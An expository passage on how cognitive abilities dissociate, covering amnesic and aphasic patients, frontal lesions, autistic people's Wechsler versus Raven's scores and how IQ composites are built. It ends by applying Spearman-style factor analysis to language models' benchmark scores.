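H.M. had been to school and learned to read before he lost his memory. If he had lost it as a baby, he might never have acquired the knowledge that helped him score 112. *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (Vargha-Khadem and colleagues, 1997) describes three young people, Beth, Jon and Kate, whose cases come close to a test of this. One had a brain injury at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. All three had damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and forgot the events of everyday life. But they went to mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low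 average to average range.

The researchers also gave Beth, Jon and Kate two learning tests on a computer. In one, they saw 20 objects, each in a different place on the screen, and then chose which of two objects belonged in each place. They went through all 20 up to ten times, and the computer showed whether each answer was right. Healthy people made 4 errors on average before learning the list. None of the three learned it. In 200 answers each, Beth made 86 errors, Jon 75 and Kate 95, where guessing would give about 100.

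The other test had the same design but paired faces with voices, and their results differed much more. Jon needed five rounds and made 20 errors, about as many as the weakest of the healthy participants. Kate learned the pairs in six rounds with 31 errors, and Beth never learned them. Beth's scans also showed damage outside the hippocampus, which may explain why her intellectual development was poorer than Jon's and Kate's.

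Researchers now call this condition developmental amnesia. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reviews a study of 18 people who had it. Their mean IQ was 95, within the normal range, but their mean memory quotient was 61, compared with 108 for matched controls. They did very well at matching words to pictures, but very badly on a test of everyday memory that included delivering a message and remembering a short route around a room. Their hippocampi were 28% to 62% smaller than normal.

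When Jon visited the researchers' laboratory in London, he usually took the lift up from the underground station. One day it was out of order and he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift, and when someone asked how he knew, he answered that he always did. He had kept his *semantic* memory, which is knowledge of facts, including facts about his own habits, but had lost most of his *episodic* memory, the ability to recollect particular events.

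Psychologists disagree about whether remembering events and learning facts are separate abilities. In *Episodic and Declarative Memory*, Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) argue that the hippocampus is necessary for remembering events but not for learning facts, which depends on the cortex around it. Larry Squire and Stuart Zola replied that a single system does both, and that the three patients may have kept enough memory for events to learn facts slowly and with effort. Jon does recollect a very few events, and his hippocampus was more active when researchers reminded him of those than when they reminded him of events he merely knew about. That fits Squire and Zola's suggestion, though it is hard to see how so little memory for events could support a normal vocabulary.

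The patient's age at injury may also matter. P.S., a woman who lost her memory at 40, kept her old vocabulary but was worse than healthy people at learning words that had entered the language since. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganise itself to learn facts in another way. They acknowledge that nobody has given the same tests to people injured when young and people injured as adults while allowing for the amount of damage. Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin found the contrast between memory for facts and memory for events in 11 patients whatever their age at injury, but all of them had been injured at birth or in childhood.

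Whichever account is right, someone who remembers very little of each day can still develop most of the knowledge and reasoning that an IQ test measures. This is stronger evidence than H.M.'s case because, under mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow, an early loss of memory could hold back every other ability. The loss did not hold back these children's vocabulary or arithmetic much.

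### Calculating without grammar

Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but Numerate*, tested three men with large lesions in the left hemisphere and severe *aphasia*, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men had great difficulty with grammar, including sentences such as "the lion killed the man", whose meaning changes when the two nouns are swapped. They also had some trouble with number words. But all three could add, subtract, multiply and divide when the problems were written in digits.

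The researchers chose problems that, like the sentences, depended on structure. The order of the numbers matters in subtraction and division, so a man who always took the smaller number from the larger would get 12 − 5 right and 5 − 12 wrong. The men handled the order correctly. They could also solve problems with brackets, such as 2 × (3 + 4), which is 14 but would come out as 10 if they ignored the brackets. They could therefore calculate without the grammar they had lost.

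An IQ test missed H.M.'s loss, but it would have exaggerated the loss in these men, because psychologists explain many of the tasks in words and require spoken answers. As with the blind mathematicians, the examiner had to test them without relying on the missing ability to find out what they could do.

In larger groups of patients, language and number skills are less clearly separate. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* found that damage to parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes was associated with poor exact calculation, but only when the analysis did not account for the severity of each person's aphasia. Language loss and poor exact calculation therefore tended to occur together in these patients. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a study of 14 people with a form of dementia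 that first affects language. They could still recognise digits and compare quantities fairly well, but they were poor at all four basic operations of mental arithmetic. Their overall number skills were still worse than those of healthy people after the researchers adjusted for language.

These results do not contradict Varley and colleagues. A stroke or dementia often damages neighbouring parts of the brain together, so a person can lose two abilities at once even if neither needs the other. But if calculation always needed grammar, no one who had lost grammar could calculate. The cases of the three men show that an adult who has already learned arithmetic can do it without grammar, but not that a child could learn it without grammar.

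Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) extend the argument to other kinds of thinking in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, a review in *Nature*. They report that some people with severe aphasia can also solve logical problems and work out what someone else believes. In healthy people, the brain areas that process language respond little when they do sums or logic puzzles. Fedorenko and her colleagues add that language is not enough for thought, since some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently but reason poorly. They make a persuasive case that adults don't need language while they are reasoning. Their evidence is weaker on how much of the knowledge adults use in reasoning could have been learned without language, which they say is important for passing on knowledge.

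### From two patients to two abilities

Someone who has lost one ability and kept another shows a *dissociation*. One such person is not enough to prove that the abilities are separate, because one of the tests may be harder. Suppose both tests draw on the same mental resource, and the easier test needs 50 units of it while the harder one needs 80. A patient whose brain damage has reduced the resource from 100 units to 60 would pass the easier test and fail the harder one.

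Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, and call the pair a *double dissociation*. In 1982, Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who had lost his command of simple sums after a haemorrhage, although he could still speak and understand. A single resource cannot explain both him and Varley's patients, as long as having more of it never lowers a score on either test. If Ann scores below Ben on the first test, she must have less of the resource than he does, so she cannot score above him on the second.

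The opposite pattern is easy to find for memory and IQ, since many people with a low IQ remember what they had for lunch. It is harder to find for memory of facts and memory of events. Tulving and Markowitsch predict that nobody will be found who can remember new events normally but cannot learn new facts, because in their theory information reaches episodic memory through semantic memory. People with semantic dementia, who gradually lose the meanings of words and objects, may be a partial exception, since they can be fairly good at recognising pictures they saw recently.

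A double dissociation does not show that the brain has a separate part for each ability. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that pronounced written words by first working out their meanings. Removing some of its connections made it worse at abstract words than concrete ones. Removing other connections that helped it settle on an exact meaning made it worse at concrete words than abstract ones. But no part of the network was reserved for either kind of word, and both sets of connections helped it pronounce both kinds.

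Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have different effects, so a researcher who studied only the most striking cases could easily misjudge what such damage usually does. His network is good evidence against inferring separate modules, but it does not support the idea of a single resource, because damage to different connections affected the two kinds of word differently.

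Researchers also choose single patients because they are striking, and some healthy people have very uneven abilities. Suppose that scores on two tests each have a standard deviation of 15 and correlate at 0.5. The gap between a person's two scores then has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 15. About 2.3% of healthy people would score at least 30 points higher on the first test than on the second, and another 2.3% would show the reverse. A researcher who tested a thousand healthy people could therefore find two who together show a double dissociation.

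This objection does not apply to H.M., because he became amnesic immediately after an operation and had an IQ score from before it. Other patients with hippocampal damage have a similar profile. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* describes three adults with IQs of 84, 94 and 98 and memory scores of 57, 63 and 73. The seven patients in *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* had a mean IQ of 105 and no problems outside memory.

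Selection still affects the averages. Doctors recognise developmental amnesia by the contrast between poor memory and ordinary intelligence, so a child whose lack of oxygen had also lowered their IQ would be less likely to receive the diagnosis. The mean IQ of 95 shows that children can have ordinary intelligence after early damage to the hippocampus, but it probably overstates how well the average child does after losing oxygen at birth.

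### Damage that lowers many scores

Other patients lose a more general ability. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2010) studied 80 people with damage to limited areas of the cortex. They measured *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and estimated how much each person had lost since the injury. They used earlier brain scans of healthy people to identify a network of frontal and parietal regions that is active during this kind of reasoning. Patients who had lost more of this network had larger drops in fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not predict a drop.

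Some language areas lie close to this network, so damage to them might have explained the result. In 2018 Woolgar, Fedorenko and others used scans of healthy people to map both systems, then worked out how much of each patient's lesion fell within each one. Damage to the reasoning network predicted the loss of fluid intelligence, but damage to the language system did not. Only damage to the language system predicted the loss of verbal fluency, which psychologists test by asking people to name as many words of a certain kind as they can. This double dissociation holds across a whole group of patients, so it does not depend on researchers selecting striking cases.

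Earlier studies had disagreed about whether frontal damage lowers intelligence. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* reports one explanation, that some frontal patients had normal IQs because older IQ tests contained too little fluid reasoning. But it also cites a study that tested reasoning with patterns and still found no effect of frontal damage. The studies that did find an effect often linked it to different parts of the brain. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* lists the left frontal pole in one study and the connections beneath the left temporal and parietal lobes in another, and criticises several for using tests that do not measure fluid intelligence. Woolgar and colleagues attributed the conflicting results to comparisons that were too coarse, since the frontal lobes are large and many frontal lesions miss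 the network altogether.

A lower score on one reasoning test does not show that many abilities fall together. Studies that gave frontal patients several other tests provide better evidence. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises earlier work by the same researchers with people who had frontal lesions, Parkinson's disease or frontotemporal dementia. The patients did worse than healthy people at sorting cards by a changing rule, verbal fluency, and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. These differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. Patients were also worse at handling several tasks at once, but fluid intelligence did not explain this difference.

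The finding about fluency is doubtful. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients with frontal lobe damage scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on fluid intelligence but 1.30 below them on fluency, and they remained worse at fluency after the same adjustment. Patients with damage on the left, where most people process language, produced fewer words than patients with damage on the right, although both groups reasoned about equally well. This agrees with the 2018 result and suggests that fluency depends heavily on language as well as on whatever the reasoning tests measure.

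People with major frontal damage sometimes fail to follow a rule they clearly understand. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* calls this goal neglect, and reports that the same frontal and parietal regions become steadily more active as healthy people take in new instructions. If these regions keep track of what a task requires, damage to them would lower scores on many different tests. Keeping track of requirements would then be a good candidate for one of the general processes in process overlap theory. This role would also explain why H.M. could still reason, since Scoville's operation left his frontal and parietal cortex intact.

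### One exception and a population

The amnesic and aphasic patients disprove the claim that abilities must all be lost together. One well-documented exception would be enough, and there are now many. The patients with frontal and parietal damage show that some abilities do partly decline together, because they share a brain network, so how many abilities a person loses depends on where the damage is.

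Neither group gives us much reason to doubt the correlations among healthy people. Suppose IQ and memory correlate at 0.5 in a population of 10,000. Adding ten people with H.M.'s scores would lower the correlation only to 0.497, and ten is probably far more cases of severe amnesia than a population of that size would have.

The correlation is misleading when used to predict the scores of someone with this kind of brain damage. H.M. had an IQ of 112. A psychologist who assumed a correlation of 0.5 would predict a memory score of 106 for him, which is 39 points too high. The people with developmental amnesia had a mean memory score of 61, from which the same calculation predicts an IQ of about 80. Their mean IQ was 95. A psychologist who knew that their damage was mainly in the hippocampus would have had good reason to expect an IQ above 80.

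## Autistic people whose two intelligence tests disagree

H.M. scored 112 on a test of intelligence and 67 on a test of memory. Many autistic people get very different scores on two tests that psychologists use to measure general intelligence. (Autism is a developmental condition that affects communication and social behaviour, and often involves intense interests or repetitive habits.) For *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence*, Dawson, Soulières and colleagues (2007) gave 38 autistic children both the Wechsler scales, a modern relative of the test H.M. took, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles. On average the children scored 30 percentile points higher on Raven's, and some scored more than 70 points higher. A percentile is the percentage of people of the same age who score lower, so a child with a gap of 70 points might be at the 10th percentile on the Wechsler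 scales and the 80th on Raven's. Typically developing children showed no such gap. The researchers found a similar contrast between autistic and non-autistic adults.

### What the two tests ask people to do

A psychologist gives the Wechsler scales to one person at a time. The scales have ten or more subtests, each with its own spoken instructions. In the children's version, the child defines words, says how two things are alike, answers questions about everyday social situations, repeats strings of digits, copies patterns with blocks and fills in symbols as fast as possible. The child has to give many of the answers aloud, and the psychologist has to judge the quality of some of them.

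Raven's has 60 puzzles of one kind. Each shows a grid of geometric designs with the last one missing, and the person picks the missing design from six or eight choices. In an easy grid, the first row might contain circles, the second squares and the third triangles, with one dot in each shape in the first column, two in the second and three in the third. The answer would be a triangle with three dots. Later puzzles combine several rules. The standard version has no time limit, needs very little instruction and requires no speech.

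Most people score about the same on both tests, and Raven's is one of the best single tests of fluid intelligence. The result was therefore hard to explain for psychologists who thought autistic people were poor at abstract reasoning. *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II* (Soulières, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) quotes one who wrote in 2002 that autistic people lacked "the mental flexibility for intelligent thought".

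Dawson and colleagues concluded that psychologists had underestimated autistic people's intelligence. One reason to agree is that the Wechsler scales depend more than Raven's on listening, speaking and quick hand movements. *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances* cites a similar result for children with hearing impairments, who score in the average range on Raven's but in the range for intellectual disability on the Wechsler verbal scale. Their verbal scores partly reflect how much spoken language they have been able to hear.

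Some autistic children can complete little or none of the Wechsler test. In *Autistic children at risk of being underestimated*, only six children, a fifth of the autistic sample, could complete any subtest. Two of the six completed only Matrix Reasoning, which resembles Raven's, and scored 11 and 12, where the average is 10. These two children would have had very low IQs if an examiner had recorded a zero for every subtest they could not complete.

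Another possibility is that Raven's overestimates autistic people's intelligence. Giofrè et al. (2019), in *The intellectual profile of children with autism spectrum disorders may be underestimated*, object that a single test gives an unreliable estimate of general intelligence. In Spearman's terms, someone unusually good with visual patterns could score high on Raven's through the specific part of the score alone, without high general intelligence. Many autistic people are good with visual patterns. They tend to do especially well on Block Design, the subtest in which they copy patterns with blocks. Soulières and colleagues report that autistic people's Raven's scores are about as high as their Block Design scores, even when all their other subtest scores are lower.

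Averaging ten subtests reduces the influence of any one skill. But errors cancel out only if they are unrelated, and trouble with spoken instructions would lower several scores together.

Soulières and colleagues reply that Raven's measures the same thing in autistic and non-autistic people, because both groups find the same puzzles hard. The error rates on the 60 puzzles correlated at 0.96 between autistic and non-autistic children. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the puzzles get more complex by design, and people would probably find the later ones harder whatever method they used.

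A brain-imaging study suggests that autistic people use a partly different method to solve Raven's puzzles. The autistic participants were as accurate as non-autistic people with the same Wechsler IQ, but they were 23% faster on the easier puzzles and 42% faster on the complex ones. Equal accuracy is a little surprising, since a gap between Raven's and Wechsler scores like the one in 2007 should have put the autistic group ahead. The autistic participants also showed more activity in visual areas of the brain and less in part of the prefrontal cortex. Solving a reasoning problem visually is still reasoning, but if the method differs, a high Raven's score may not go with the same other abilities in autistic people as it does in other people.

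### Later studies of the gap

Dawson and Soulières, working with Nader, Courchesne and colleagues, found the gap again with the fourth edition of the children's Wechsler test. *Does WISC-IV Underestimate the Intelligence of Autistic Children?* (2014) compared 25 autistic children, who had all learned to speak late or in an unusual way, with 22 typical children. Four of the autistic children scored in the range for intellectual disability on the Wechsler test, but none did on Raven's. Seven scored above the 90th percentile on Raven's, and none did on the Wechsler test. The gap varied widely, with five children scoring at least 50 percentile points higher on Raven's and another five scoring within 10 points on the two tests. Eleven children took the tests on different occasions, but leaving out those who waited more than a year between them did not change the results.

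Soulières and colleagues studied people with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that doctors then gave to autistic people who had learned to speak on time. The 32 adults had a larger gap between their two test scores than non-autistic adults did, but the 25 children did not have a significantly larger gap than typical children.

In Frankfurt, Bölte, Dziobek and Poustka (2008, *Brief Report*) examined the scores of 48 autistic people. The gap between the two tests was only 9 percentile points, and it appeared only in people whose Wechsler IQ was below 85. The researchers called the claim that psychologists had underestimated autistic intelligence "somewhat premature".

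| Study and group | Wechsler percentile | Raven's percentile | Gap in percentile points | Approximate gap in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nader and colleagues, autistic children | 21 | 60 | 39 | 16 |
| Typical children | 75 | 73 | −2 | −1 |
| Soulières and colleagues, Asperger adults | 47 | 74 | 27 | 11 |
| Non-autistic adults | 69 | 81 | 12 | 6 |
| Soulières and colleagues, Asperger children | 52 | 59 | 7 | 3 |
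| Typical children | 69 | 72 | 3 | 1 |
| Bölte and colleagues, autistic people | 3 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Non-autistic people | 83 | 79 | −4 | −3 |

The gap in Frankfurt looks much smaller in percentile points than in IQ points. Most people score near the middle of the IQ scale, so the ten points from 95 to 105 cover about 26 percentile points, while ten points near either end cover far fewer. The autistic people in Frankfurt had a mean Wechsler IQ of 72 and a mean Raven's IQ of 82, which are only 9 percentile points apart. In IQ points, their gap was about as large as the Asperger adults' gap and nearly two-thirds as large as the one Nader and colleagues found.

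The finding that only people with low Wechsler IQs had a gap may be partly a statistical effect. When two tests correlate imperfectly, people selected for low or high scores on one tend to score closer to the average on the other. In the autistic group in Frankfurt, the two tests correlated at 0.74. Given that correlation and the group's averages and spreads, the expected Raven's score is about 75 for someone with a Wechsler IQ of 60 and about 103 for someone with a Wechsler IQ of 110. The clinical comparison group, made up mostly of people with other psychiatric diagnoses, did not show this pattern, but their two scores correlated at 0.99, so the effect would be very small in that group. The average gap across the whole autistic group does not depend on selecting people by their scores, so this effect cannot explain it.

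In the later study, adults with Asperger syndrome did better on Raven's than on the verbal part of the Wechsler test, and children with Asperger syndrome did about equally well on both. These results contradict another prediction by Bölte and colleagues, that Raven's would underestimate people with Asperger syndrome, many of whom are strongest in language.

Recent meta-analyses compare the parts of the Wechsler test with one another instead of comparing the total score with Raven's. *Cognitive Profile in Autism and ADHD* (2024) combined results from over 1,800 people with autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The autistic people scored in the typical range for verbal and nonverbal reasoning, but about one standard deviation below average in processing speed.

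In *Cognitive Profile of Autism and Intellectual Disorder in Wechsler's Scales*, Ferreira, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed 31 studies and found a similar pattern. Autistic people without intellectual disability averaged 100 for perceptual reasoning, 99 for verbal comprehension, 92 for working memory and 88 for processing speed. Their full-scale IQ averaged 95, only five points below their perceptual reasoning score, which suggests that slow processing alone would not produce a gap of 16 points. The children in the study by Nader and colleagues also averaged only 84 for verbal comprehension, probably because of their early difficulties with speech.

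### How ten subtests become one IQ

The fourth edition of the children's test has ten main subtests. Three measure verbal comprehension, three perceptual reasoning, two working memory and two processing speed. Each subtest score is on a scale where the average for the child's age is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. The psychologist adds the scores within each area and uses a table to convert each sum into an *index score*, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The sum of all ten subtest scores gives the full-scale IQ in the same way. Verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning therefore each have 30% of the weight, and working memory and processing speed each have 20%. This rule is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one subtest can make up for a low score on another.

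The publisher bases the tables on a large sample of children, but a formula comes close. If the subtests correlate at 0.4 on average, the sum has a standard deviation of 3 × √(10 + 90 × 0.4), or about 20.3, and

full-scale IQ ≈ 100 + 15 × (sum − 100) / 20.3

Suppose Maya and Leo, who are the same age, get these subtest scores:

| | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 10, 10, 10 | 7, 7, 7 |
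| Perceptual reasoning | 10, 10, 10 | 15, 15, 15 |
| Working memory | 10, 10 | 9, 9 |
| Processing speed | 10, 10 | 8, 8 |
| Sum | 100 | 100 |
| Full-scale IQ | 100 | 100 |

Maya's index scores are all 100. If subtests within the same area correlate at 0.6, Leo scores about 129 in perceptual reasoning, which puts him in the top 3% of children, and about 82 in verbal comprehension, where about 88% of children do better. His other two index scores are about 94 and 89. A third child with Leo's verbal and perceptual scores swapped would also have an IQ of 100. Leo would probably do much better than Maya on Raven's, because it resembles the perceptual reasoning subtests.

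A full-scale IQ can also be further from 100 than the average of the index scores. *Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder of All Ages, Levels of Symptom Severity* covers 101 autistic children. Among the 49 with an IQ of at least 100, the weighted average of the four index scores was 108 and the mean IQ was 110.5. Among the other 52, the weighted average was 93 and the mean IQ was 90. Few children score well above average in all four areas, so a child who does ranks higher overall than in a single area. Similarly, a child who scores below average in all four ranks lower overall.

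The choice of subtests also affects scores. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) dropped some timed tasks that depended on hand coordination and added two untimed visual reasoning tasks. According to *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV Cognitive Profile in Autism Spectrum*, these changes more than doubled the gap between autistic children's nonverbal scores and their lower verbal scores.

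### Whether a total from uneven scores means anything

Some guides advise psychologists not to interpret a total like Leo's. In their guide to the fourth edition (2004), Dawn Flanagan and Alan Kaufman advise against it when the highest and lowest index scores are 23 or more points apart, about 1.5 standard deviations. They argue that such a total does not describe any single ability. The psychologist can sometimes use a shorter composite of the verbal and perceptual subtests instead, but they advise against that too if those two index scores are 23 or more points apart. Leo's are 47 apart, so he would get a profile with no total.

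If the four index scores correlate at 0.5 with one another, this rule would affect about 42% of all children, because their highest and lowest scores would be at least 23 points apart.

In 2007 Catherine Fiorello, James Hale and colleagues presented statistical evidence against using full-scale IQ for children with learning disabilities, ADHD or brain injuries. They divided the variation in full-scale IQ into parts that the index scores shared and parts unique to one index score. The shared part was small, so they argued that full-scale IQ did not reflect one general ability in these children. But full-scale IQ is a sum of the same subtests that make up the index scores, so this analysis mainly describes how full-scale IQ is put together and cannot show whether it predicts anything else.

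In the same year, Marley Watkins, Joseph Glutting and Pui-Wa Lei compared children whose index scores were far apart with children whose scores were close together. They found that full-scale IQ predicted school achievement about equally well in both groups. Watkins and other colleagues reported a similar result in 2008 for achievement measured about three years after the IQ test.

This is to be expected if Spearman's one-factor model is right and every subtest has the same loading. The average of the ten scores is then statistically independent of how far they spread around it, so an uneven profile would not be evidence that the average is too high or too low, or a reason to trust it less. But this assumes that the same model fits every child. It would not fit a child who cannot follow spoken instructions, and for that child an uneven profile is useful evidence that the average is too low.

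The results on achievement may also depend on children being uneven in different directions. Suppose reading depends 70% on verbal ability and 30% on perceptual ability. A child who scores 80 on verbal ability and 120 on perceptual ability has an expected reading score of 92, while a child with the reverse scores has an expected reading score of 108. Both children average 100, so predicting 100 for each is wrong by 8 points, but the errors cancel out on average. In a group like the one Nader and colleagues studied, where most children have weaker verbal scores, the errors would not cancel, and the total would tend to overestimate the children's reading. The studies by Watkins and his colleagues were not specifically about autistic children, so they don't rule this out.

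Watkins and his colleagues have the better evidence, and it supports keeping the total score even when a child's profile is uneven. But Flanagan and Kaufman are right that the total describes such a child poorly. A teacher who knew only that Leo's IQ was 100 would not know that he needed help with language, or that he could do much harder visual problems than his classmates.

Bölte and colleagues asked for long-term studies of how well each test predicts how autistic people function later in life, which could also help settle the dispute over Raven's. Ferreira and colleagues report that full-scale IQ correlates more strongly with everyday living skills in people with neurodevelopmental conditions than in typically developing people. This supports using the Wechsler scales in practice. But poor language could lower both IQ and everyday skills, so the correlation does not show that someone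 with a low Wechsler IQ reasons poorly.

### Savant abilities

The best-documented savant skills are in music, art, memory, mental arithmetic and naming the weekday of any date. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man* and memorised thousands of books. He was probably not autistic.

Estimates of how common savant skills are depend on how they are defined. In a survey that Bernard Rimland published in 1978, parents reported such skills in about 10% of 5,400 autistic children. Patricia Howlin and colleagues (2009) found them in nearly 30% of 137 autistic people, but they included people with an exceptionally high score on a Wechsler subtest. A 1977 survey of American institutions for people with intellectual disabilities found savant skills in only about one resident in 2,000. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert estimated that fewer than 100 living people had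 skills that would be astonishing in anyone.

Full-scale IQ barely reflects such skills. The Wechsler test does not test music or calendar dates. Even a child who scored 19, the maximum, on one subtest and 10 on each of the others would have an IQ of only about 107.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that many autistic people object to the word "savant". It replaced "idiot savant", an offensive term that became a stereotype of autistic people, and the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not recognise savant syndrome as a condition. They cite Joseph Straus, who recommends treating savant skills as part of the normal variation in human ability. In his view, a person's interests and abilities may make an extraordinary skill possible, so it is misleading to say the person has the skill despite a disability.

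## Whether language models' benchmark scores rise and fall together

A total score for AI models would be useful for prediction, as IQ is, if models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. To check this, researchers apply Spearman's method to a table of benchmark scores, with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

### Twelve benchmarks and one large factor

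In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used scores from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator that runs the same tests on every model. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 421 that had scores on enough benchmarks, and analysed twelve benchmarks. Eight cover subjects such as graduate-level science, physics, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. The other four, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid work. For example, GDPval rates models through pairwise comparisons of their work on professional tasks, and another benchmark tests whether models can carry out multi-step banking procedures.

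The main results come only from the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The average among Spearman's four school subjects was 0.72.

Zhu also calculated the first *principal component*, the weighted sum of the twelve scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. It accounted for 79.4% of that variation. This figure adds little to the average correlation, because if every pair of benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.79, the share would be (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or about 81%. The share is well above the 40 to 50% typical of human test batteries, but the comparison is loose because psychologists choose the tests in a battery to cover different abilities, and these benchmarks were not chosen that way.

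*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar result for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark's loading on it was above 0.76. Its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two studies are not independent.

### How many factors there are

Even if the first component is large, others could also be substantial. Statisticians measure a component's size by its *eigenvalue*, the amount of variation it accounts for, on a scale where each benchmark contributes 1 to the total. Zhu's analysis has twelve benchmarks, so its eigenvalues add up to 12. The first is 9.53 and the second is 0.91.

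Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since such a component accounts for more variation than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those of random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks. In Zhu's random data, 5% of first eigenvalues exceeded 1.79, and 5% of second eigenvalues exceeded 1.57. Both rules therefore keep one factor for the 96 configurations. By the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs how well a statistical model fits against how many parameters it needs, four factors are best.

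Earlier studies gave a wider range of answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the first, a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues. They analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Their three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards, as they expected with so few language models.

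In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They first tried to group the tests by abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that loaded on every test and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. According to Kearns, the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation.

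In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, knowledge of specialised fields and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number of factors using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors account for 85% of the variation.

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors |
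|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of models specified in advance | 2 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variation | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis or Kaiser's rule | 1 |
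| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Bayesian information criterion | 4 |

Kaiser's rule does not account for chance. If 60 models had random scores on 44 unrelated benchmarks, more than a dozen components would pass it. Real benchmarks are correlated, so chance would produce fewer components, but with so few models some of the eight factors could still be accidental. Maimon and colleagues recovered all eight after leaving out 30% of the models at random. This is only modest evidence that the factors are real, because any accidental pattern in the full data would largely remain in the other 70%. Some of the factors are also weak. For example, no benchmark has a loading above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement.

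Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated. As with Thurstone's axes, this assumption can divide whatever the benchmarks have in common among several factors, so finding eight of them is not evidence against a general factor. They chose eight as a compromise between statistical support, stability and ease of interpretation, and do not claim that it is the one correct number.

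Kearns used parallel analysis, as Zhu did, but kept five factors. One likely reason is that his sample was much larger. With thousands of models, chance produces smaller eigenvalues, so weaker factors can pass the test. But parallel analysis treats every model as independent, and his data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models on that leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models. The effective sample was therefore much smaller than 4,395, and the test was probably too lenient.

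### Whether economic benchmarks measure something else

Companies use leaderboards to decide which model to buy. If benchmarks of paid work measured only general ability, which other benchmarks already measure, buyers would learn nothing new from them. Zhu used two tests to check whether work benchmarks measure anything else, and the results seem to conflict.

In one test, Zhu subtracted from each score the amount that the model's release date would predict, then repeated the factor analysis. Parallel analysis again kept a single factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had loadings of at least 0.50 on the same factor. But that factor was not specific to paid work, because a general-knowledge benchmark had a loading of 0.69 on it and a hard programming benchmark from outside the economic group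 had a loading of 0.82.

In the other test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks in two ways, one using a model's average score and the other using its scores on three factors. Zhu fitted each formula to four-fifths of the configurations and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every configuration had been in the test group.

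With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights on the predictors, the average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors for 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores had a standard deviation of 1. Two, four or five factors also did better than the average. The gain was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks, but the result on the fourth, a test of using software tools, was compatible with no gain.

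The advantage reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which make predictions by repeatedly splitting the models into groups. With these methods, the three factors increased the mean squared error by 0.23 in one case and 0.18 in the other. The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods were less accurate even when they used only the average, and 96 configurations are few for methods this flexible. Still, because the advantage depends on the method, it is not strong evidence that models have several distinct abilities.

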